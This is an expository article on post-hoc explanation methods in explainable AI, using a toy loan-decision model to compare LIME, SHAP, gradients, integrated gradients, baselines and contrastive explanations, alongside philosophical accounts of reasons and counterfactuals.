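# Post-hoc explanations and the question of why an AI system chose an action

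## What is being asked when someone asks why an AI system chose an action?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to explain why an AI system produced a particular output. In the early 1970s, this took little extra work. MYCIN, a research program that diagnosed bloodstream infections, used rules written by hand and could list the ones that had contributed to a diagnosis. Most current systems learn their behaviour from data and store it in millions or billions of numerical parameters, and listing those does not explain an output. Researchers have therefore built methods that take a finished system and, in a separate step, produce an account of one of its decisions. This account is called a post-hoc explanation. It can be a set of scores for the inputs, a change that would have altered the result, or a sentence of reasons.

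The field is large but lacks agreed foundations. *Position* (2026), which draws on a literature survey and on answers from researchers and practitioners, reports no consensus even on what constitutes an explanation. Some of that disagreement arises because "Why did it do that?" can be a request for at least five different things, and a good answer to one can be useless or misleading as an answer to another.

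### A loan application

A toy model is enough to show this. A lender's system looks at three facts about an applicant, each coded 1 if true and 0 if not: a late payment (L), high debt (D) and a short credit history (S). It can refuse the loan, refer the application to a person, or approve it. Each action gets a score, and the highest score wins:

- refuse = 0.1 + 0.6 × L × D
- refer = 0.4 + 0.1 × S
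- approve = 0.6 − 0.3 × L

One applicant has all three marks against her, so L = D = S = 1. Refuse scores 0.7, refer 0.5 and approve 0.3. The system refuses her.

Three yes-or-no inputs allow only eight kinds of applicant, so the system's whole behaviour fits in a small table. When the referral column gives two figures, the higher one applies to applicants with a short history.

| Late payment | High debt | Refuse | Refer | Approve | Action |
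|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.1 | 0.4 or 0.5 | 0.6 | approve |
| no | yes | 0.1 | 0.4 or 0.5 | 0.6 | approve |
| yes | no | 0.1 | 0.4 or 0.5 | 0.3 | refer |
| yes | yes | 0.7 | 0.4 or 0.5 | 0.3 | refuse |

A short history raises the referral score by a tenth, but this doesn't change the decision for any applicant. This is easier to see in the table than in the formulas.

### Five questions in one word

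When the applicant asks why, she may want to know which inputs drove the refusal score. Late payment and high debt drove it jointly. Either one alone leaves the score at 0.1, but together they raise it to 0.7. Short history has no effect. Feature attribution methods, of which LIME and SHAP are the best known, answer this kind of question by giving each input a number meant to measure its contribution. Even in this simple case, it is hard to decide how to divide the increase of 0.6 between two inputs that have no effect separately.

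Or she may have a particular alternative in mind, which philosophers call the foil. "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" concerns a gap of 0.4. The late payment widens this gap by helping to raise the refusal score and by taking 0.3 off approval, while her short history plays no part. "Why did you refuse me rather than pass me to a person?" concerns a gap of 0.2. Here her short history matters because it favoured referral, and the gap would have been 0.3 had her history been longer. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, follows the computer scientist Tim Miller in holding that good answers to why-questions typically have this contrastive form.

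On a third reading, the question is what the system was trying to achieve. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) separates teleological explanations, which cite a goal or purpose, from mechanistic ones, such as "the car stopped because it ran out of gas". Nothing in the three loan formulas represents a goal. The lender had one, presumably to avoid bad debts, but citing it describes the lender rather than the system. It is less clear whether more capable systems have goals. List argues that if goals and beliefs explain a system's actions better than its low-level algorithm does, that is evidence that the system is an agent. He also reports the objection that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different prompts and so may have no stable beliefs to cite.

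She may also be asking whether the decision was justified. Even if the system applied its formulas correctly, the decision could be unjustified because the late payment was a clerical error or because the rule itself is unfair.

She may also want to know what options the system had. Referral was one, and it came second. That could matter more to her than any list of inputs, since a person might have listened. An unchosen action is one that was open to the system at the moment of decision but that it did not take; here there were two. A smaller loan was never an option, and analysing L, D and S would not reveal that. The question about goals depends on this one, because an action can be explained by goals only if the agent had options. List breaks such an explanation into steps: the agent has several options, evaluates them in the light of its goals, and picks one on that basis.

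XAI researchers have compiled their own lists of the questions users ask. The question bank in *Questioning the AI* (2020) grew out of an effort to match existing explanation methods to the user questions they can answer, and *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) lists its categories. Some concern the system as a whole: its inputs, outputs, performance and how it works. Others concern a single case: why this result, why not a different one, what would follow from a change, and what it would take to get another result or keep the present one. Justification has no category of its own, which is unsurprising because the list started from what existing methods could do. *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (2026) points out that each technique answers a structurally different question, and that the usual interface leaves users to work out which one answers theirs.

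American credit law requires a lender that refuses her credit to answer something close to the question about inputs. Since amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, the lender has had to state its "principal reasons". As Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) explain in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, the official interpretation requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice naming late payment and high debt would seem to meet this requirement without mentioning referral.

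### Accurate explanations and convincing ones

The loan system is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough that a person can follow its decision rule without a separate method to explain it. This makes it a good test of post-hoc methods, because anyone can check what a method reports about the refusal against the formulas. Real systems rarely allow this check. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, favour interpretable models where developers can build them, but note that this is hard for systems that work on text, images or health records, where an equally accurate simple model may not exist.

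Too many explanations fit a decision when we work from outside the system. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) observe that infinitely many explanations can account for a single decision, just as infinitely many curves pass through a single point. "The system refuses people with a late payment and high debt" fits our applicant. So does "the system refuses people with a short history", but testing it on an applicant with a short history and no late payment disproves it, because the system approves that applicant. Sheh and Monteath reserve the word "introspective" for explanations drawn from the process that made the decision, and call the rest post-hoc rationalisation. They warn that the person reading an explanation may have no way to tell which kind it is.

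Suppose the lender's letter gives her short credit history as the reason. She may well believe it, because lenders do care about credit history. The explanation is plausible, meaning that it convinces a person, but unfaithful, meaning that it does not match what the system computes. The distinction in this form comes from a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts their view that faithfulness comes in degrees, and insists that any check of an explanation must be able to refute it, which a reader's approval cannot do. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) repeats Lipton's earlier warning that developers can optimise post-hoc explanations for plausibility and so hide a flawed decision process. An explanation can also be faithful but not plausible. Sheh and Monteath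 note that a program could dump its entire memory at every instruction, which would be an accurate account of the computation but no use to anyone.

Whether an explanation is faithful depends on what it claims about the model. Suppose the explanation for a refusal is "late payment". Removing the late payment lowers the refusal score from 0.7 to 0.1, so the score depends on it. Removing everything else also lowers the score to 0.1, so the late payment is not sufficient for the original score. The explanation is accurate if it means that the score depends on the late payment, but not if it means that the late payment is sufficient, and "late payment" doesn't specify which. Shanklin and colleagues find the same gap in much of the literature, where a list of important features or a set of attribution scores does not specify what it claims about the model, and different tests of faithfulness assume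 different claims. With large models, nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers also have to measure faithfulness through proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the validation of those proxies an open problem.

### What moved the decision and what would justify it

Philosophers of action use the terms "normative reason" and "motivating reason" to separate defending a decision from explaining it. A normative reason is, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in some way. A motivating reason is the one for which the agent in fact acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity may be both a good reason for it and the government's own reason. But if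 some ministers voted for the tax because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, the good reason still exists, but they did not act on it. Jonathan Dancy says that there is a single notion of a reason here, which we can use to ask two questions.

The applicant was refused because of the term 0.6 × L × D. The justification for refusing would be different, perhaps that borrowers with late payments and high debts default often enough to make such loans a mistake. That fact, if it is one, appears nowhere in the system. Calling the term a "motivating" reason stretches the word a little, since a formula has no point of view. For a system like this one, "motivating" can only mean whatever produced the output. The encyclopedia allows for a third category, explanatory reasons, which account for an action without being what the agent took to favour it. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024)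 leaves open which category AI explanation should take as its model.

Babic and colleagues use this distinction to argue that post-hoc methods are meant to provide motivating reasons but ordinarily fail to, and that people subject to automated decisions are instead owed a justification, which needs only normative reasons. They compare this to an appeals court, where the judge reviews the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion and does not try to find out what the trial judge was thinking. They also argue that understanding a decision rule is not enough, using the example of an organ-allocation rule that is simple, public and fair except that it marks down patients who drive a red sports car. Everyone can see exactly how the rule works, and they lose trust in it as a result.

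The example is convincing, but the larger conclusion is less convincing because of a footnote in the same paper. There the authors concede that evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe would be relevant. They treat this as an extreme exception, but in lending it is close to the central case. Shanklin and colleagues point out that one purpose of the American notices is to discourage discrimination, and a lender that refused someone because of a protected characteristic could easily disclose an innocuous reason instead. That reason might even be a good one, but a justification that would have supported the same result does not settle whether something forbidden influenced the decision.

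### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

In much of the literature, researchers answer why-questions with counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. The term is used for two different things.

A counterfactual can describe what the same system would have done with a different input. If the applicant had made no late payment, the system would have approved her; if her debt had been low, it would have referred her. Anyone with access to the system can confirm both statements by running it again with the changed input. Work on classifiers usually uses counterfactuals in this sense, which also applies to agents. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes methods that generate a similar situation in which the agent would take a different action. Lenders can turn such a statement into advice, which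 *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) treats as a recommendation, not a reason for the decision. The same paper also describes using these counterfactuals to challenge a decision when the feature that makes the difference is one the lender had no right to consider.

In the other sense, the input stays fixed and the action changes. For example, one might ask what would have happened if the system had referred this same applicant, with her late payment, her debts and her short history. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) calls this a hindsight query, which asks, after the outcome of one action is known, what the outcome of another would have been. The loan system provides a small part of the answer, its score of 0.5 for referral. Rerunning its formulas can't show whether the reviewer would have lent her the money or whether she would have repaid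 it, because those outcomes depend on the reviewer and the applicant. Researchers who work with simulated environments can answer such questions more easily than a bank, which has no equally trustworthy simulator of its customers. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), for instance, shows people videos of what follows when an agent takes an action other than the one it chose.

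A claim that "it would have been different if…" may take a second to verify or may be impossible to verify, depending on which part of the sentence varies.

### Claims and records

All the explanations so far are claims about a system that someone or something produces after the decision, and they can be false. A record is data captured at the time of the decision. For example, when the system refuses the applicant, it could also write a line to a file: inputs 1, 1, 1; refuse 0.7, refer 0.5, approve 0.3; action, refuse; date and time.

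Records can be incomplete or forged. If the lender had stored only the word "refuse" and the time, the 0.5 for referral would be lost. Engineers have defences against forgery. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a scheme for language-model agents in which the surrounding software signs a receipt every time the agent uses a tool. If the model's output then lists five search results and the receipt records three, the mismatch is visible, and anyone who edits the receipt invalidates its signature. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines a more general property for agents. Each entry in the record must bind together who acted, the inputs and outputs at that moment, and the action's place in the sequence, so that nobody, including the operator, can later deny or alter any of these without detection.

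Such schemes protect what the software recorded, but they do not make it record more, and a signature is valid even if the signed figure was wrong when the software recorded it. The definition of nonrepudiation also covers only executed actions of kinds designated in advance, such as tool calls and file writes, so it excludes actions the system did not choose. *Counterfactual Receipts*, a self-published essay, complains that virtually all existing logging captures actions taken. The essay promotes a commercial product, but the definition supports its complaint on this point.

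Even the full line in the lender's file does not explain the refusal, because it gives the 0.7 without the formula behind it. It can still show that an explanation is false. If a letter told the applicant that the system had no option except refusal, the entry for referral would contradict it. The file would not contradict a letter that attributed the refusal to her short history, because it shows S = 1 and a refusal, as that explanation would predict. To show that this explanation is also false, someone has to run the system again with S = 0 and see that it still refuses her.

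## How do attribution methods decide which inputs mattered?

Feature attribution methods rerun the system many times with changed inputs, as in that test of the short history, or do the equivalent with calculus. They then reduce the results to one number per input. The refusal score is hard to divide this way because late payment and high debt raise it only when they occur together. Four well-known methods divide that joint effect differently, and for the same applicant and formula, their numbers for the late payment can range from 0 to 0.6.

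The formula is refuse = 0.1 + 0.6 × L × D. The applicant has L = D = S = 1, so her score is 0.7.

### LIME: a simpler model fitted around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A linear model is easy to read because it multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. A complex model isn't linear overall, but it may be close to linear around a single case. LIME therefore fits a linear model to the complex model's outputs around that case and reports the coefficients. The fitted model is called a surrogate because it stands in for the original. LIME only needs to be able to run the original model.

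LIME first describes the case in terms a person can follow, such as which words a text contains or which patches of an image are visible. It then makes variants by deleting some words or greying out some patches, and runs the original model on each one. It gives each variant a weight that falls quickly with distance from the original case. Finally, it looks for the linear model with the smallest weighted squared error, using no more than a set number of inputs so that the explanation stays short.

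The loan system has only eight possible inputs, so we can use all of them instead of sampling. If we weight all eight equally, the best linear fit is −0.05 + 0.3 × L + 0.3 × D, with a weight of zero for short history. For our applicant, it predicts 0.55, while the model gives 0.7. No linear rule can reproduce a product, so the fit is off by 0.15 for every kind of applicant, too high for some and too low for others.

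Equal weights leave out the "local" part of LIME. Suppose instead that a variant's weight halves with each mark removed from the applicant's file. Then the two coefficients are 0.4 and the prediction is about 0.63. As the weights fall off faster, the coefficients approach 0.6 and the prediction approaches 0.7. The importance of the late payment therefore depends on a setting that the applicant will probably never see. The explanation also depends on how many inputs the lender allows in it. If the lender allowed only one, LIME would have to pick between late payment and high debt. Because the two are interchangeable in the formula, the letter would mention one and omit the other for no good reason.

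Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring the surrogate's error on the variants and showing it to the user.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, shows in its best-known experiment how the method can still be useful. The researchers deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first alone and then with the image patches that LIME had picked out. Before seeing the patches, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is decent evidence that LIME can expose a crude dependency, though the researchers had planted this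 one and made it about as strong as possible.

### SHAP: a difference shared out among the inputs

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley developed to divide a payoff among players who earn it jointly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players and the model's output as the payoff. The calculation starts with every input absent, adds the inputs one at a time, and records how much the output changes with each addition. It repeats this for every possible order, and each input's score is the average change from adding it.

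For now, we set absent inputs to 0. Three inputs can be added in six orders. The late payment raises the refusal score only if high debt is already present, which is the case in three of the six orders. The rise is 0.6 each time, so the average across all six is 0.3. High debt also gets 0.3, by the same reasoning, and short history gets 0. These three values plus 0.1, the score with every input absent, equal 0.7, the score with all three present.

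The general formula for input i, out of M inputs, is:

φᵢ = Σ over T of [ |T|! × (M − |T| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(T and i) − v(T) ]

Here T runs through every set of inputs that doesn't include i, |T| is the number of inputs in it, and v(T) is the output when only those inputs are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of T come before i. For the late payment, only the sets "high debt" (weight 1/6) and "high debt and short history" (weight 2/6) contribute. These weights add up to 1/2, so the late payment's attribution is half of 0.6, or 0.3.

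Lundberg and Lee justify averaging over orders with a proof that, once we have fixed what "absent" means, only one set of additive numbers satisfies three conditions: the numbers add up to the actual output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's number doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. Under these conditions, two inputs that do nothing separately but add 0.6 together get 0.3 each. This even split is a well-motivated convention, but 0.3 isn't the value of any part of the loan formula.

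The number of sets doubles with every added input, so real systems need approximations. Lundberg and Lee's approximation, KernelSHAP, recovers the same values from a LIME-style weighted fit. Its weights force the linear model to be exact for the actual case and for the case with every input absent. On the loan example, this gives 0.1 + 0.3 × L + 0.3 × D. The coefficients match those of the equal-weight surrogate, but the errors differ. This model is exact for applicants with both marks or neither, and 0.3 too high for applicants with only one.

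Attribution methods also have to define what it means for an input to be absent, because most models can't run with a blank and need some value in its place. Lundberg and Lee define the output with some inputs missing as the average output among cases that have the same values for the remaining inputs. To make the calculation manageable, they approximate this average by drawing the missing values from the data as if the inputs were independent. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call the first definition observational and the approximation interventional. The two can give very different results.

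Suppose that half of the lender's applicants have all three marks and half have none. The average refusal score is 0.4. Anyone who learns only that an applicant has a short history can infer the other two marks and expect a score of 0.7. Observational SHAP therefore gives each input 0.1, including the short history, which the refusal formula doesn't use. Interventional SHAP gives 0.15 to late payment, 0.15 to high debt and 0 to short history.

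*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) found the same effect in a toy hiring model that looks only at whether an applicant is male. Observational SHAP split the credit evenly between being male and being good at lifting, even though the model ignored lifting ability. Merrick and Taly point out that this would mislead anyone checking the model for bias. Observational SHAP measures what learning an input would tell an observer about the output, while interventional SHAP measures how the output changes when someone changes the input. Both are reasonable things to want to know, but only interventional SHAP is about the hiring model alone, because observational SHAP also depends on who applies.

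### Gradients, saliency maps and integrated gradients

Neural networks allow a quicker approach, which uses the gradient. This is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly, and the software that trains a network already computes quantities of this kind. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed the gradient of an image classifier's score for one class with respect to every pixel. It took the largest absolute value across each pixel's colour channels and displayed the results as a saliency map, a picture that is brightest where a small change to a pixel would alter the score most. Like LIME, this method treats the model as roughly linear near the case being explained, but it needs only one backward pass through the network.

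To apply this to the loan system, we have to pretend that its inputs can take values between 0 and 1. The slope for late payment is 0.6 × D, which is 0.6 for our applicant, and the slope for high debt is also 0.6. These add up to 1.2, twice the amount by which her score exceeds 0.1, because each slope describes changing one input while the other stays at 1. Removing either the late payment or the debt would lower her score by 0.6, and so would removing both.

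When an applicant has neither mark, the slope of her score is zero for each, although gaining both would raise the score to 0.7. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, regard this kind of insensitivity as a serious defect. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, yet the input is responsible for the whole output.

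Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline, a reference input to compare the actual one with. They suggest a black image for image classifiers. The method moves from the baseline to the actual input in a straight line, averages each input's slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that input has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average slope for input i between b and x

where x is the actual input and b the baseline. From a baseline of all zeros, the loan inputs rise together. When they have reached 0.5, the slope for late payment is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Over the whole journey it climbs steadily from 0 to 0.6, so its average is 0.3, and since L has moved by 1, late payment gets 0.3. High debt gets the same and short history gets nothing. As with SHAP, the numbers add up to the difference between the two scores. For a real network the software approximates the average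 by taking between 20 and 300 steps along the line.

SHAP and integrated gradients agree here, but they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, where both baselines are zero and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first input because it determines the minimum. The Shapley calculation gives each input half. The researchers concede that preferring one answer to the other "seems somewhat subjective".

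Axioms don't settle the matter either, because proving that only one method has certain properties is only as persuasive as the case for wanting those properties. Both methods were introduced with a list of desirable properties and the claim that no other method has them all. For integrated gradients, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the original claims, and it offers four new lists that do single out the method within a class of methods.

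### The baseline is part of the question

If we change only SHAP's baseline, from all zeros to L = 1, D = S = 0, the baseline score is still 0.1. But the late payment is now present in both the baseline and the applicant's file, so it can't account for any of the difference between their scores. SHAP therefore assigns the full 0.6 to high debt and nothing to late payment.

| Calculation | L | D | S | What the numbers describe |
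|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, eight inputs weighted equally | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | the linear rule that fits best over every kind of applicant |
| Surrogate, weight halved per mark removed | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | the linear rule that fits best among applicants like her |
| Gradient | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | the effect of changing one input and leaving the rest alone |
| SHAP from all zeros | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | the gap between her score and that of an applicant with no marks, averaged over orders |
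| Integrated gradients from all zeros | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | the same gap, divided along a straight path |
| SHAP from L = 1, D = S = 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | the gap between her score and that of an applicant whose only mark is a late payment |

Every row is correct. "Why is my score higher than that of someone with a clean record?" and "Why is it higher than that of someone who also paid late?" are different questions, so their answers should differ. Printing the numbers without the question can mislead readers. Almost anyone who read a letter listing "high debt: 0.6, late payment: 0" would conclude that the system ignores late payments.

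Merrick and Taly argue that whoever wants the explanation should choose the baseline deliberately, as part of the question they are asking. They compared two baselines for a high-income borrower rejected by a model trained on data from Lending Club, a lending company. With all applications as the baseline, the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got an attribution of 0.00. With only accepted applications, they got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution both times, at 0.10 and 0.11, but an applicant who saw only the first set of results would have thought that income and debt played no part.

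In practice the baseline is often a default. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists an all-zero input, an average over the data and random draws among the options researchers have considered. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) points out that when the inputs are yes-or-no facts, an all-zero baseline can never give credit to an input whose value is 0. Suppose an applicant has high debt and a short history but no late payment. Only the absence of a late payment keeps her refusal score at 0.1, but an all-zero baseline gives that absence an attribution of 0. A baseline with high debt, a short history and a late payment gives it −0.6. Integrated gradients has the same problem with images, where a black baseline gives black pixels no credit, whatever they depict.

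Averages cause a different problem. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), SHAP values explain why the output differs from the average output, but there may be no possible case with that average output. In the loan system, if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the average refusal score is 0.25, and late payment and high debt each get 0.225 for raising our applicant's score from there to 0.7. But no applicant has a score of 0.25, because the only possible scores are 0.1 and 0.7.

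An average can also hide large effects that point in opposite directions. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had a tiny average attribution, even though it was the largest influence in over 60% of comparisons with individual reference cases.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a strong reason to think that a better method couldn't make the choice unnecessary. They show that eight attribution methods, including all four described here, fit a linear model to the original model and differ only in which neighbourhood they fit it to and how they measure the error. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) restates this result. Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem: if the original model isn't linear, any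 linear explanation that does well in one neighbourhood does badly in some other.

The loan example is consistent with the theorem. The linear rule implied by the gradient is exact for our applicant and for anyone who lacks just one of the two marks, but wrong by 0.6 for someone who lacks both. SHAP's rule, with an all-zeros baseline, is exact for our applicant and for someone who lacks both marks, but wrong by 0.3 for anyone who lacks just one. The equal-weight surrogate is wrong in every case, but by at most 0.15.

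When the original model is linear, the methods largely agree. The approval score, 0.6 − 0.3 × L, is linear, and all four methods attribute −0.3 to late payment if the baseline is zero. The baseline still matters, because one that includes a late payment changes this attribution to 0.

### Which methods are in use

Shapley-based attribution dominates for tabular data, which is data in rows and columns, like a lender's. Merrick and Taly (2019) described it as the emerging de facto approach. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues call it the de facto standard in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026). Several of them work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, so this is a judgement by practitioners, not a count of deployments. Günther and colleagues (2025) list Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, among the most prominent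 methods, along with two that don't score inputs. They group LIME with the gradient methods, which makes sense because its coefficients approach the gradient as its neighbourhood shrinks. They also doubt that what holds for linear models carries over to complex ones.

"Shapley values", however, refers to several different methods. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, complained that these methods gave such different results that the uniqueness proof had become meaningless. Seven years later, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions, which differ in what replaces an absent input. They left out some theoretically attractive versions because production systems need an answer in milliseconds.

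The study had 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, and covered 3,735 case reviews, some with an explanation and some without. No version was best on every technical measure. None made participants' decisions more accurate, but the explanations made participants more confident. This is worrying because companies install such tools partly so that people can catch the model's errors.

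### What an attribution states

An attribution summarises how an output varies with the inputs. The loan system multiplied two numbers, and the values in its attribution, "late payment 0.3, high debt 0.3", appear nowhere in that calculation. The attribution therefore doesn't mean that the system considered the late payment, then the debt, and added their effects.

This limit is deliberate in integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues impose an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires two networks that give the same output for every input to get the same attributions, however differently they work inside. The lender could replace its refusal formula with a lookup table, or with a program that checks the debt first and looks at payments only if the debt is high. The attributions would not change, so they can't be evidence about which of these the lender is running. Sundararajan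 and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they have not addressed the interactions between inputs or the logic of the network. LIME and KernelSHAP have the same limit because they use only the model's inputs and outputs.

The interactions affect how much our applicant would gain by clearing her debt. A second lender could use refuse = 0.1 + 0.3 × L + 0.3 × D, which gives her the same score of 0.7 and the same attributions from SHAP with an all-zeros baseline. But clearing her debt would lower her refusal score to 0.1 with the first lender and only to 0.4 with the second.

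An attribution for one action's score also leaves out the other actions. Ribeiro and colleagues explain each of a classifier's possible answers separately. For a photograph that a network labelled as an electric guitar, with acoustic guitar second and Labrador third, they produced a separate picture for each label. Simonyan and colleagues likewise worked with the raw score for a class. Many networks convert these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. An attribution for a probability depends on the competing scores, but it is still a list of inputs and doesn't show which alternatives those scores belong to. Attributing the difference between two actions' scores is possible, but it requires a separate calculation.

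Suppose the lender changes the approval formula from 0.6 − 0.3 × L to 1.2 − 0.3 × L. The applicant now scores 0.9 for approval and gets her loan. The attributions for her refusal score are still 0.3, 0.3 and 0.

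## Why this action rather than another?

An attribution for one action's score leaves out the other actions, but people who ask why usually want a comparison. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications and concluded that people usually ask why an event P happened instead of some other event Q, called the foil.

Speakers often leave the listener to guess the foil, and a wrong guess produces a useless answer. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. "Because he hates tea" explains why he chose water over tea, but not why he drank at all.

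Knowing the foil also shortens the answer. Miller found that people rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event, and settle for one or two causes out of a sometimes infinite number. *Explainable AI* (2017) adds the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that someone answering a contrastive question only needs to know how the two cases differ, and can ignore the causes they share.

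### A cause that makes the difference

In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), Lipton argues that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite something that helped cause P and that has no counterpart in the events leading up to Q's failure to happen. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) quotes this rule as the canonical example of a contrastive theory and suggests that XAI researchers build on such theories.

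Lipton's later paper *Making a Difference* defends the rule against two rival accounts. On one of them, we explain why P happened rather than Q by explaining P and noting that P ruled out Q. If that were enough, whatever explained a runner's win over one opponent would explain his win over all of them. But a runner's steroid use explains his win over a clean opponent, not his win over one who also took steroids.

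The philosopher David Lewis proposed the other rival, which is to cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. Lewis explained why he once went to Monash University rather than Oxford by citing Monash's invitation. Lipton replies that if Oxford had invited him too, Monash's invitation would not explain the choice. The invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. Lipton's rule excludes it, because Oxford's invitation would correspond to Monash's.

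Suppose the loan applicant has a brother who, like her, paid late and has a short credit history, but who has little debt. The system refers him to a person. If she asks why it refused her and not him, the answer under Lipton's rule is her debt. Her late payment also helped cause the refusal, but it doesn't explain the difference because he paid late too.

She is more likely to ask why the system refused her rather than approved her, and then there is no second person to compare her with. Lipton concedes that his rule works smoothly only when there are two actual cases. He also leaves open how to handle several differences, especially if they work against each other. Both problems are easier to handle with a computer model, because researchers can run it on an invented second case and measure what each difference contributes.

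*Explaining Explanations in AI* also cites the philosopher D.-H. Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations are inevitably contrastive and argues that older theories could handle contrasts anyway. He may be right about explanation in general, but the loan applicant still needs different answers for different foils.

### Attributing the gap between two scores

To make an attribution contrastive, researchers apply the usual method to the difference between two scores. For "refuse rather than approve", this difference is:

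(0.1 + 0.6 × L × D) − (0.6 − 0.3 × L) = −0.5 + 0.6 × L × D + 0.3 × L

Refusal scores 0.5 lower than approval for someone with no marks, but 0.4 higher for our applicant. SHAP with an all-zeros baseline therefore divides a change of 0.9 among the applicant's marks. It splits the joint effect of 0.6 evenly between late payment and high debt, and also assigns late payment the 0.3 by which it lowers approval's score.

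| Question | Gap with no marks | Gap for her | L | D | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why refuse rather than approve? | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Why refuse rather than refer? | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

Late payment counts for twice as much when the foil is approval. Short history favoured referral, so its number is negative. In this way, attribution gives Lipton's opposing differences a size and a sign.

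With SHAP or integrated gradients, we can get the same numbers by subtraction. Late payment has an attribution of 0.3 for refusal and −0.3 for approval, so the difference is 0.6. A lender can therefore answer any contrastive question of this kind without computing more attributions, provided it has already computed them for every action and not only for the chosen one.

Each row of the table compares two actions and leaves out the third, which can mislead. The second row gives late payment and high debt equal shares of refusal's lead over referral, so the applicant might infer that removing either would get her application referred to a person. Removing the high debt would do so. Removing the late payment also puts referral ahead of refusal, 0.5 to 0.1, but approval then scores 0.6, so the system chooses approval instead.

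### Contrast in language models

The lender's system has three actions, but a language model picks its next token, which is a word or part of a word, from tens of thousands, so a question without a foil is much vaguer. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied contrastive attribution to these models. They gave GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", and it predicted "barking". Ordinary attributions usually put the most weight on the last word before the prediction. In this case, that word is "from", which makes a verb ending in "-ing" likely but doesn't favour "barking" over "crying" or "walking". The word that favoured "barking" was "dog" when the foil was "crying", and "stop" when the foil was "walking".

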